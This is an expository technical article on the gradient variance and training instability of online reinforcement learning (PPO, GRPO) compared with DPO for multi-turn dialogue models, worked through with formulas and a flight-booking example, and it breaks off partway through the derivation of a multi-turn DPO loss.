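# Online reinforcement learning and offline preference optimisation for multi-turn dialogue: variance, instability and how they compare

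## How models are trained on conversations

Training a language model for multi-turn dialogue means adjusting it so that whole conversations go well, not only single answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Before dialogue training starts, the model has learned to write fluently in a much larger stage called pretraining, and developers have usually fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. They then have two main families of methods. In online reinforcement learning, the model talks with users, or with programs that imitate users, and an algorithm makes the replies from successful conversations more likely. In offline preference optimisation, developers collect pairs of better and worse replies beforehand, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely without holding any new conversations. Online reinforcement learning has a reputation for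 noisy learning signals and for training runs that go wrong partway through. Offline preference optimisation is simpler and cheaper, but it trains the model on conversations that the finished model would not have produced itself.

### A booking with a missing date

Suppose someone wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle on 14 March, and opens the chat by asking for the flight without naming the day. A competent booking assistant asks for the date before it books anything, rather than guessing as a poor one would. Researchers use similar tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play customers, one of whom has to book a one-way New York–Seattle flight through an AI agent.

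A *turn* is one message from the model and the user message it answers, so the request for a flight and the question about the date make up the first turn. The *history* is everything said before the model's next reply. The *policy* is the model under training, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies given the history. After the opening request, it might give a 30% chance to asking about the date and 20% to booking immediately. A *rollout* is a conversation, or the rest of one, that the current policy produces by talking with a user. Real customers are slow and expensive, so the user is usually a *user simulator*, a language model instructed to play a customer with a certain goal.

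A *conversation-level reward* is one score for the whole conversation, usually given at the end. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops, success depends on the final state of the company's database, regardless of how the customer phrases things. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that the database must match a reference copy and the agent's messages must contain any information the task requires. For the Seattle flight, the reward could be 1 if the right ticket for 14 March is in the database and 0 if it isn't.

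Some replies are hard to score before the conversation ends. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that users normally want a direct answer, but that a chatbot without enough information may do better to ask a question. Someone who rates the reply on its own can hardly tell which case applies, because the value of the question depends on the user's answer and on what the chatbot does with it.

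The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed agent, built on GPT-5.5, through τ-bench with different users. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the customer. With two small pretrained models in the same role, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people. A rising reward during training therefore shows that the assistant is improving with its simulator, which may be much easier to deal with than real customers.

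### The conversation as a decision process

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, write a conversation of $H$ turns as a decision process, a standard mathematical description of repeated choices with uncertain results. The user's first message $x_1$ comes from some collection of tasks. At turn $h$ the model has the history $s_h = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$, samples a reply $y_h$, and the user answers with $x_{h+1}$:

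$$y_h \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_h), \qquad x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $T$ gives the probabilities of the user's possible next messages. The conversation receives a reward $R$ when it ends. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, the average reward over the conversations this policy and user might have.

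Dialogue differs from answering a single question because $T$ is random. When asked for a date, one customer says "14 March", another says "whenever is cheapest", and a third changes the destination. The assistant also has only partial information, because the date is known only to the customer (or written in the simulator's instructions) until the customer discloses it. Each reply becomes part of the next history, so changing the policy changes the situations it will later have to handle; an assistant that never asks for dates, for example, gets no practice at using the answers.

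### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

Computing $J(\theta)$ exactly would take a sum over every possible conversation. Developers instead sample a batch of rollouts and estimate from them the direction in which to move the parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimator, which for whole replies reads

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid s_h)\, \hat A_h\right]$$

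The hat on $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ marks an average over the batch. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid s_h)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes reply $y_h$ more probable. $\hat A_h$ is the estimated *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from the same starting point. The update raises the reply's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The probabilities of the user's messages don't depend on $\theta$ once the history is fixed, so they drop out of the gradient. Phan and colleagues therefore keep the user's words and the results of tool calls in the history but leave them out of the loss.

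PPO (proximal policy optimisation) estimates the expected reward with a *critic*, a second model trained to predict the reward from the conversation so far. If the critic predicts 0.4 after the opening request, a conversation that ends with the right ticket (reward 1) has an advantage of 0.6 at that point, and a failed one (reward 0) has an advantage of −0.4. Subtracting the prediction, called a *baseline*, reduces noise without changing the average gradient. In practice, PPO often uses a more elaborate estimate that includes the critic's predictions from later in the conversation.

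PPO then limits how far one batch can move the policy. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token $k$ the algorithm computes the ratio

$$\rho_k(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid s, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid s, y_{<k})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the batch and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the reply already written. The objective to maximise is

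$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min\left(\rho_k \hat A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_k\right)\right]$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ often set to 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability beyond 0.12 does not increase the objective further. The limit is one-sided because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a change that makes the objective worse still counts in full. The limit matters because PPO takes several update steps on each batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result, Schulman and colleagues got 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. These tasks did not involve dialogue, but a single oversized update is a risk there too.

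For a language model the critic is expensive, since it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train when only the last token receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which dispenses with the critic and samples a group of $G$ outputs from the same starting point. With rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

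$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take four attempts at the Seattle booking, of which one succeeds. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In the plain version every token that the model wrote in a conversation shares that number. An assistant that correctly asked for the date and then booked the wrong airport would see its good question pushed down along with the mistake. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing.

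GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective and subtracts a *KL penalty*, $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which discourages the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, from moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question and $\beta = 0.04$ when training on mathematics.

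The name GRPO now covers a range of recipes, so two "GRPO" results may come from rather different algorithms. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), also on mathematics, uses a popular variant that drops the KL penalty, sets separate upper and lower clipping limits, and filters out groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. In dialogue, *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 rollouts per task and clipped at 0.2 on one side and 0.28 on the other.

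### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on triples of a history $s$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, and needs no rollouts or critic. In the booking example, $y_w$ could be the question about the date and $y_l$ an announcement that the assistant has booked a seat for tomorrow.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as penalised reinforcement learning: maximise the expected reward $r(s,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The policy that achieves this has a known form,

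$$\pi^*(y \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(s,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(s,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$. They then assume the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a rater prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(s,y_w) - r(s,y_l))$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. $Z(s)$ can't be computed in practice, but both replies follow the same history, so it cancels (pairs of whole conversations need more care). What remains is a loss to minimise over the recorded pairs:

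$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss depends on how far the policy has raised the probability of $y_w$ and lowered that of $y_l$ relative to this copy, whatever their original probabilities. The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the policy must move before a pair's influence on training fades. Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of the date question and halved that of the premature booking. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside the logarithm has risen only from 0.50 to 0.53, and the pair's influence is almost as strong as at the start. With $\beta = 0.5$, the term has reached 0.67 and the pair's influence has fallen by a third.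 A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO as a stable replacement for RLHF, which they called a "complex and often unstable procedure", though they optimised only single replies in their dialogue test. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) agree that the DPO loss avoids the noisy reward estimates of PPO and GRPO, but they note that nothing guarantees how much a fall in the loss will raise the expected reward.

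### Who wrote the earlier turns, and who wrote the replies

The words "online" and "offline" blur two separate choices, the source of the outputs a model trains on and the source of the history before them. *DeepSeekMath* calls a method online if the current policy generates the outputs it trains on, and offline if the initial model generated them. That definition is enough for a mathematics problem, because the history is just the question. In a conversation, the history also contains the assistant's earlier replies, so a description of the method must also say where those came from.

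| | Compared replies come from elsewhere | Compared replies come from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier turns are recorded** | Last-turn DPO | Iterative DPO; static-history GRPO |
| **Earlier turns come from the current policy and a user** | Expert replies to the policy's own histories | Fully interactive GRPO |

Last-turn DPO is the standard way to apply DPO to recorded dialogue. As Gao and colleagues describe it, developers treat everything before the final reply as one long prompt and train only on a recorded pair of final replies.

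Iterative DPO keeps the recorded prompts but generates new replies to them. In each round of *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the latest models write two responses to a prompt, a preference model picks the better one, and the new pairs join the training data. Lanchantin and colleagues measure how fresh the replies are by the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model: one for fully online training, infinitely many for offline, and values such as 10 or 100 for what they call semi-online. Their prompts were single questions, so the scale describes only the columns of the table.

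Static-history GRPO samples a group of new replies to a recorded history. In the booking example, the log might already contain a polite question about the date and the customer's answer, and the model generates only the next reply. Fully interactive GRPO starts from the opening request and continues the conversation from the policy's own first reply, good or bad. Wang and colleagues trained dialogue models both ways. They group static-history training with offline DPO because the histories come from fixed logs, while the definition in *DeepSeekMath* would make it online because the current policy samples the replies.

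Methods in the remaining cell are rare in dialogue work. The best-known related method is DAgger, from imitation learning, in which the learner acts and an expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

Not every experiment fits these categories neatly. Gao and colleagues also tried a setting in which the model wrote all its own replies but the user's questions came from a dataset in a fixed order. In this setting, a customer would say "14 March" at the same point in the conversation even if the assistant had never asked for a date.

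### Three meanings of instability

People who call reinforcement learning "unstable" may mean that its gradients are noisy, that repeated runs give different results, or that training collapses within a run. Each problem can occur without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A gradient is noisy when two batches of rollouts from the same policy push the update in quite different directions, which happens easily when one late score is used to judge many random steps. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists this variance among the main obstacles to stable reinforcement learning. It also cites evidence that pretrained language models can train stably over a meaningful range without aggressive noise reduction, so a noisy gradient doesn't necessarily make training unstable. It can contribute to instability, though. In *The Optimal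 Token Baseline* (2026), which studied reasoning and tool use, a baseline that lowered gradient variance also lengthened the period of stable training.

Developers can see how much results differ between runs by repeating the same training with another random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. Wang and colleagues ran each of their dialogue experiments three times. Agents trained interactively with an unadapted simulator averaged 89.3% accuracy in tutoring conversations about mathematics, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The untrained starting model's accuracy also varied by 0.6 points, so some of the spread probably comes from testing rather than training. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely.

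*Training collapse* is a lasting fall in reward or output quality during a run that had been improving. *R³L* (2026) shows this in a GRPO run on a text game about household tasks. The gradient norm, the overall size of the proposed update, jumped above 400 near step 190, just as the collapse began.

Two experiments, neither involving dialogue, differed in whether collapse depended on the random seed. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on rollouts from an outdated copy of the policy. At each of the higher learning rates, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch of rollouts, and until then their average rewards had agreed to within 0.02. Close agreement between seeds therefore does not show that training is stable. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), two of three seeds of an 8-billion-parameter agent fell into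 the same early collapse, while the third did not.

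## Theory: why learning signals from sampled conversations are noisy

Theory explains noisy gradients much better than it explains collapse. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that a single score for a whole reply gives the right gradient on average, even when the credit belongs to particular tokens. Their proof covers single replies, but the argument extends to conversations by also averaging over the user's messages. The noise comes from sampling, because any batch of conversations of practical size can give an estimate far from that average.

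### One reward after H turns

Let $u_h = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid s_h)$ be the direction that makes the sampled reply at turn $h$ more probable. With one reward $R$ at the end and a baseline $b$, a single conversation gives the estimate

$$\hat g = (R-b)\sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h$$

At any given history, these directions average to zero over the replies that the policy might choose, because the probabilities always sum to one:

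$$\mathbb{E}[u_h \mid s_h] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s_h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_h) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s_h) = 0$$

A baseline that depends only on the history therefore can't change the average gradient. The directions at different turns are also uncorrelated, so their expected squared lengths simply add up. If those lengths are unrelated to the size of $R-b$, the variance summed over all parameters is

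$$\text{Var}(\hat g) = \left[\text{Var}(R) + (\mathbb{E}[R]-b)^2\right]\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|u_h\|^2 - \|\nabla J\|^2$$

The sum gains a term with every turn, so longer conversations produce more noise unless their rewards vary less. Setting $b$ to the expected reward removes the second term in the bracket but leaves the variance of the reward, $\text{Var}(R)$.

### A toy conversation

Now suppose the policy makes one choice per turn, which is right or wrong with equal probability, and let $R$ be the share of right choices. Each turn has its own parameter, the log-odds of choosing correctly, so $u_h$ is $+\tfrac12$ after a right choice and $-\tfrac12$ after a wrong one. The reward has mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $1/(4H)$. Changing one choice from wrong to right raises the reward by only $1/H$, and the average gradient for that turn's parameter is $1/(4H)$.

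Without a baseline, the variance of one turn's gradient is

$$\left(\frac{1}{4H}+\frac14\right)\frac14 - \frac{1}{16H^2}$$

Dividing the variance by the squared mean, $1/(16H^2)$, gives $H^2+H-1$. The exact baseline, $b=\tfrac12$, removes the $\tfrac14$ inside the bracket and leaves $H-1$. Averaging over $n$ conversations divides either figure by $n$. At ten turns, reducing the noise to the size of the signal therefore takes 109 conversations without a baseline, or 9 with one.

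So far the user has had no influence on the score. Suppose the user's reaction to each reply also adds or subtracts $\tfrac12$ at random before the average over turns. The user then contributes as much variance as the model, so $\text{Var}(R)$ doubles and the ratio with an exact baseline rises from $H-1$ to $2H-1$. The ratio grows faster with $H$ if the user's mood affects the whole conversation. If a good or bad mood adds or subtracts 0.25 from the final score, the ratio gains $H^2/4$, because the mood doesn't average out over the turns, while each choice affects the score less as $H$ grows.

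| Turns | No baseline | Exact baseline | Exact baseline, random reactions | Exact baseline, random mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 4 | 9 | 10.25 |
| 10 | 109 | 9 | 19 | 34 |
| 20 | 419 | 19 | 39 | 119 |

*Variance of one turn's gradient divided by its squared mean, for a single conversation.*

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a general way to split this variance into three parts, which come from the situation the policy has reached, the action it samples there, and everything that happens afterwards. In a task it analyses, the choice of action contributed far less than the later events. In dialogue, these later events include the user's answers, which stay random even if the model always gives the same reply.

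### Turns that make no difference

Every turn in the toy conversation matters equally, but real conversations also contain greetings, acknowledgements and confirmations, where several replies would work equally well. The average gradient from such a turn is zero, but a method like GRPO still multiplies $u_h$ by the score of the whole conversation, which adds noise. Because all turns share the same model parameters, this noise affects the same weights that the useful turns update.

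*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines *decision density*, $\rho$, as the fraction of turns where the choice of response affects the reward. Adding routine turns while keeping the number of decisive turns fixed makes the variance of a conversation-level gradient grow in proportion to length, but its mean stays about the same size. A perfect critic would give every routine turn an advantage of zero, which, under the paper's assumptions, improves the signal-to-noise ratio (the mean gradient divided by its standard deviation) by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

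They tested the prediction with a small transformer choosing doors in an artificial maze, a task very different from dialogue. The exact critic improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 17.4 when one turn in 51 was decisive, and by 2.3 when every turn was. The effect on learning was much smaller. The conversation-level method needed about 2.1 times as many training steps as the critic method when one turn in 51 was decisive, and about the same number when every turn was. The learning test used a critic estimated from extra rollouts instead of the exact one, so the 17.4 and the 2.1 aren't directly comparable, and counting steps leaves out the computation those rollouts need. Still, a developer deciding whether to use a critic should probably consider how many turns are routine as well as how long the conversations are.

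### How good is a group average?

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO's group average is a good substitute for a critic when groups are large. With $G$ attempts, the main part of the gradient's error equals the error with the exact baseline and shrinks as $1/G$, while the extra error from estimating the baseline shrinks as $1/G^2$. Their main analysis covers single-turn reasoning and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

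The toy conversation gives a sense of scale. If each attempt is compared with the average of the others, the ratio of variance to squared mean for a group is

$$\frac{H-1}{G} + \frac{H+1}{G(G-1)}$$

With five turns and eight attempts, this comes to 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the exact baseline and 3.6 for no baseline. With two attempts, it is 5, compared with 2 for the exact baseline.

Bigger groups have a price, because a fixed budget of $N$ rollouts then covers fewer tasks. Zhou and colleagues derive an error of roughly

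$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G}\right)$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between tasks and $c_3$ comes from the estimated baseline. The best group size is then about $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, whatever the budget. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds on this result and turns the choice of group size into the problem of estimating $c_3/c_1$.

### Groups that teach nothing

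If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, all $G$ rewards in a group are equal, and the group gives no gradient, with probability

$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

At a 5% success rate, all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so about 66% of groups give no gradient. The share is the same at a 95% success rate and under 1% at 50%. With 32 rollouts per group, the number Wang and colleagues used for dialogue, the share at a 5% success rate falls to about 19%. If 5% is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty, both the 66% and the 19% are underestimates, because the formula is convex in $p$.

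Long conversations easily fall in this range. If a model has a 75% chance of handling each turn correctly and a task requires every turn to be correct, it succeeds in 24% of five-turn tasks but only 5.6% of ten-turn tasks. With eight rollouts per group, the share of groups without a signal rises from about 11% to 63%. Partial rewards avoid exact ties, but they cause other problems if the differences in reward are mostly noise.

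The groups that do give a gradient are those with mixed results, and their average is a biased estimate of the success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that it overestimates low success rates and underestimates high ones. In the 5% example, the mean success rate in mixed groups is $0.05/0.34$, or about 15%, so the estimated advantage of a rare success is too small on average. The overall gradient can still be unbiased, because the result of Zhou and colleagues also includes the groups that contribute zero.

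In an extreme case, all attempts within every group receive the same score. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by reading documents, with two attempts per group. By step 200, every attempt received the minimum score of −2.0, and the policy-gradient loss was exactly zero. The missing signal explains why training on the reward could not correct the model's failure, but not why the failure began.

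### Dividing by a small standard deviation

When one of eight attempts succeeds, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33. GRPO divides the advantages by this number, which triples them. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise calculates that leaving out the division shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of three. When one of 64 attempts succeeds, the division makes them about eight times larger.

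For rewards of 0 or 1, this changes the objective. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on each task. A small improvement at success rate $p$ therefore has weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a 50% success rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Very hard and very easy tasks gain influence relative to those in between. The extra weight may be useful for hard tasks, but there is less reason to want it for tasks that the model has almost mastered.

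When scores are graded, the division can also amplify random differences between them. Suppose a judge model rates eight equally good conversations and its ratings differ by a hundredth of a point by chance. After the division, these differences produce advantages as large as those between real successes and failures. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the gradient's error for a task has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the task's rewards. The problem is likely to matter more in open-ended dialogue, where a judge often supplies the reward, than in booking tasks, where the outcome can be checked against a database.

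### A baseline for each history

A single baseline per task fits the start of a conversation best, since all attempts begin there. By the fifth turn, one attempt may have nearly finished the booking while another has confused the airports. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, a paper on tool use, split the difference between a reward and its mean into three parts. Write $V(s_h)$ for the expected reward at history $s_h$, and $Q(s_h,y_h)$ for the expected reward once the model has given reply $y_h$. Then

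$$R-\mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{V(s_h)-\mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{earlier turns}} + \underbrace{Q(s_h,y_h)-V(s_h)}_{\text{this reply}} + \underbrace{R-Q(s_h,y_h)}_{\text{later events}}$$

Only the middle part is the true advantage of the reply. In the toy conversation, $h-1$ of the $H-1$ units of noise come from earlier turns and $H-h$ from later ones. In a ten-turn conversation, a baseline that accounts for the history would remove all nine units at the last turn, where they all come from earlier turns, but none at the first, where they all come from later ones.

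Suppose the chance of a successful booking is 0.4 at the start and falls to 0.05 after the assistant picks the wrong airport. The assistant then rereads the request and offers a correction, which raises the chance to 0.2. The true advantage of this reply is +0.15, but measured against the starting baseline of 0.4 it averages −0.2. This error biases the advantage, and Li and colleagues describe it as a bias that can reverse updates. In a plain policy gradient, though, the error adds noise but no bias, because it depends only on the history and so affects every possible reply at that point equally and cancels on average. Clipping and division by the standard deviation can disturb the exact cancellation.

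PPO's critic estimates $V(s_h)$, and it can also replace some of the later events with a prediction. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, starts from the change in predicted reward over one turn, $\delta_h = V(s_{h+1})-V(s_h)$, with the actual reward in place of the next prediction at the end. Without discounting, it combines these changes as

$$\hat A_h = \delta_h + \lambda\delta_{h+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{h+2} + \dots$$

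At $\lambda=1$ the sum simplifies to $R-V(s_h)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline and all the noise from later turns remains. At $\lambda=0$ only the critic's next prediction counts, which would remove all the noise from the toy example if the critic were perfect. A real critic's mistakes enter the gradient directly. If it overrates apologies by 0.1, every update favours apologies, and collecting more conversations won't average the error away.

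The choice of $\lambda$ also depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. In a web-shopping task, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, found that $\lambda=0.9$ worked well when the critic worked turn by turn, but they had to keep $\lambda$ at 1 when each token counted as a step. A factor of 0.95 per step leaves 63% of a signal after nine steps and practically nothing after a thousand.

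Even an unbiased critic has to be fairly accurate. Pernot and Retault show that random critic error brings back the noise from routine turns, and that the gain levels off once its variance exceeds the decision density. The conversations that most need a critic therefore also need the most accurate one. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes learning from later predictions as resource-intensive and potentially unstable for language models, and says that training on final rewards should be enough for a moderate number of turns. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that critic errors can destabilise training on search tasks. Gao and colleagues do without a critic by comparing two rollouts from a shared history.

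### Ratios that multiply

All these calculations assume that the conversations came from the very policy that the algorithm is updating. In practice, developers often take several update steps on one batch, or update the policy while long conversations are still running. An exact correction would multiply each conversation's contribution by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The user's messages drop out, as they do from the gradient, which leaves a product over all $T$ tokens that the model wrote:

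$$W = \prod_{k=1}^{T}\rho_k$$

*VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. If the token ratios are independent, with mean 1 and variance $\delta$, the variance of $W$ is $(1+\delta)^T-1$. For $\delta=0.01$, where a typical ratio differs from 1 by 10%, the variance is 1.7 after 100 tokens, 144 after 500 and about 21,000 after 1,000. A conversation with ten turns of 100 tokens reaches the last figure, and a few conversations would then dominate the batch. Under a bound from *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), the product over 1,000 tokens can lie anywhere between 0.00005 and 22,000 even if no token's probability has changed by more than about 1%.

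*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) gives this large range and variance as the reason developers can rarely use the exact gradient for whole replies. PPO and GRPO treat each token's ratio separately, which keeps the variance low but ignores how the new policy has changed the chance of reaching that token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes multiplying only the ratios up to the current token, which corrects for the earlier text without adding noise from the later text. Developers can also use the geometric mean of the ratios, which stays in a narrow range at any length but is no longer an unbiased correction. For a single update on fresh conversations, every ratio equals 1 and the problem disappears, but each batch can be used only once.

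### What DPO avoids and what it keeps

DPO has none of these ratios, since it makes no attempt to estimate an average over the current policy's conversations. Write $m$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$ in its loss. The gradient for a pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid s)\right]$$

The loss has no upper limit, but the weight $\sigma(-m)$ always lies between 0 and 1. No freshly sampled reward multiplies the gradient, so the same pair and parameters always produce the same update. The only randomness comes from choosing the pairs for each batch, and computing the gradient over the whole dataset with fixed parameters would remove it.

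The remaining noise is in the data. If 30% of raters disagree with the majority on each pair, and each pair has one label, about 30% of the labels will go against the majority. Further passes over the data repeat those labels instead of averaging them out. A small dataset also adds noise. With 100 labels on a choice that people prefer 60% of the time, the standard error of the estimated preference rate is about 5 percentage points. An online method can reduce its sampling error by running more conversations, but an offline method has to collect more labels.

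A fixed dataset does not solve credit assignment either. In a toy example, two conversations differ at a certain turn, and a rater prefers the one with more right choices overall, tossing a coin if they tie. The preferred conversation contains the right choice at that turn about 75% of the time when there are five turns, and 68% when there are ten. The other turns act as label noise, which remains in the dataset permanently.

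### Noisy gradients and failed training

Optimisation theory does connect variance to progress. For a step of size $\alpha$ on an objective whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, quote the standard guarantee

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})]-J(\theta_t) \ge \left(\alpha-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\right)\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\text{Var}(\hat g)$$

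The penalty for noise contains $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step still makes progress on average. In the five-turn toy conversation, the inequality guarantees improvement for $L\alpha$ below 0.067 without a baseline and below 0.4 with the exact baseline, which allows steps six times as large. By this analysis, noise slows training and limits the learning rate but need not cause collapse.

Gradient variance alone doesn't determine which policy training reaches. Chung and colleagues studied a problem with three possible actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, which give equally noisy gradients. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs converged to the best action, while with the lower one, some runs settled on an inferior action. A low baseline makes most sampled actions look better than expected, so training keeps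 reinforcing whichever actions happen to be sampled. They also proved that, in one case, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a worse policy, while a noisier baseline leads to the best policy with certainty.

These experiments used natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update according to how strongly it changes the policy's probabilities. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this method can reach the best policy with an expected-reward baseline even though its variance has no upper limit. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Both papers concern small problems with a few actions, so they don't show which baseline to use for a chatbot, but they do rule out the claim that less variance always means safer training.

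Agent experiments don't settle this question either. *Turn-PPO* (Li and colleagues) attributes GRPO's crashes partly to noisy advantages, and PPO avoided the crashes. But switching to a critic also gives each turn its own advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variance. Even an exact gradient would fit the model to its simulator rather than to real customers.

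## Theory: extending preference optimisation to whole conversations

Last-turn DPO treats the earlier turns as a fixed prompt, so both replies in a pair share the same history and the normalising term $Z(s)$ cancels. Developers can also split the conversation at any other turn. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a voice assistant that generates several candidate replies at each user turn. A scoring system then forms pairs that share the history up to that point. *TurnWise* (2026) trains Olmo 3 7B with ordinary DPO on multi-turn pairs whose preferred replies come from a stronger model than the rejected ones.

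Pairs like these require judging each reply, which is often harder than judging the whole conversation. But two conversations usually share only their opening message. From the second turn on, their histories differ, each history has its own $Z(s)$, and these terms no longer cancel automatically.

### Summing over the model's turns

The simplest extension puts the probability of a whole conversation into the DPO loss. For a conversation $\tau$ that opens with $x_1$, this probability is

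$$\pi(\tau \mid x_1) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid s_h) \prod_{h=1}^{H-1} T(x_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h)$$

Dividing by the same expression for the reference model removes every factor $T$, because the user's probabilities don't depend on which model wrote the reply. What remains is a sum of log-ratios over the model's own turns:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h^w \mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h^w \mid s_h^w)} - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h^l \mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h^l \mid s_h^l)}\right)\right]$$

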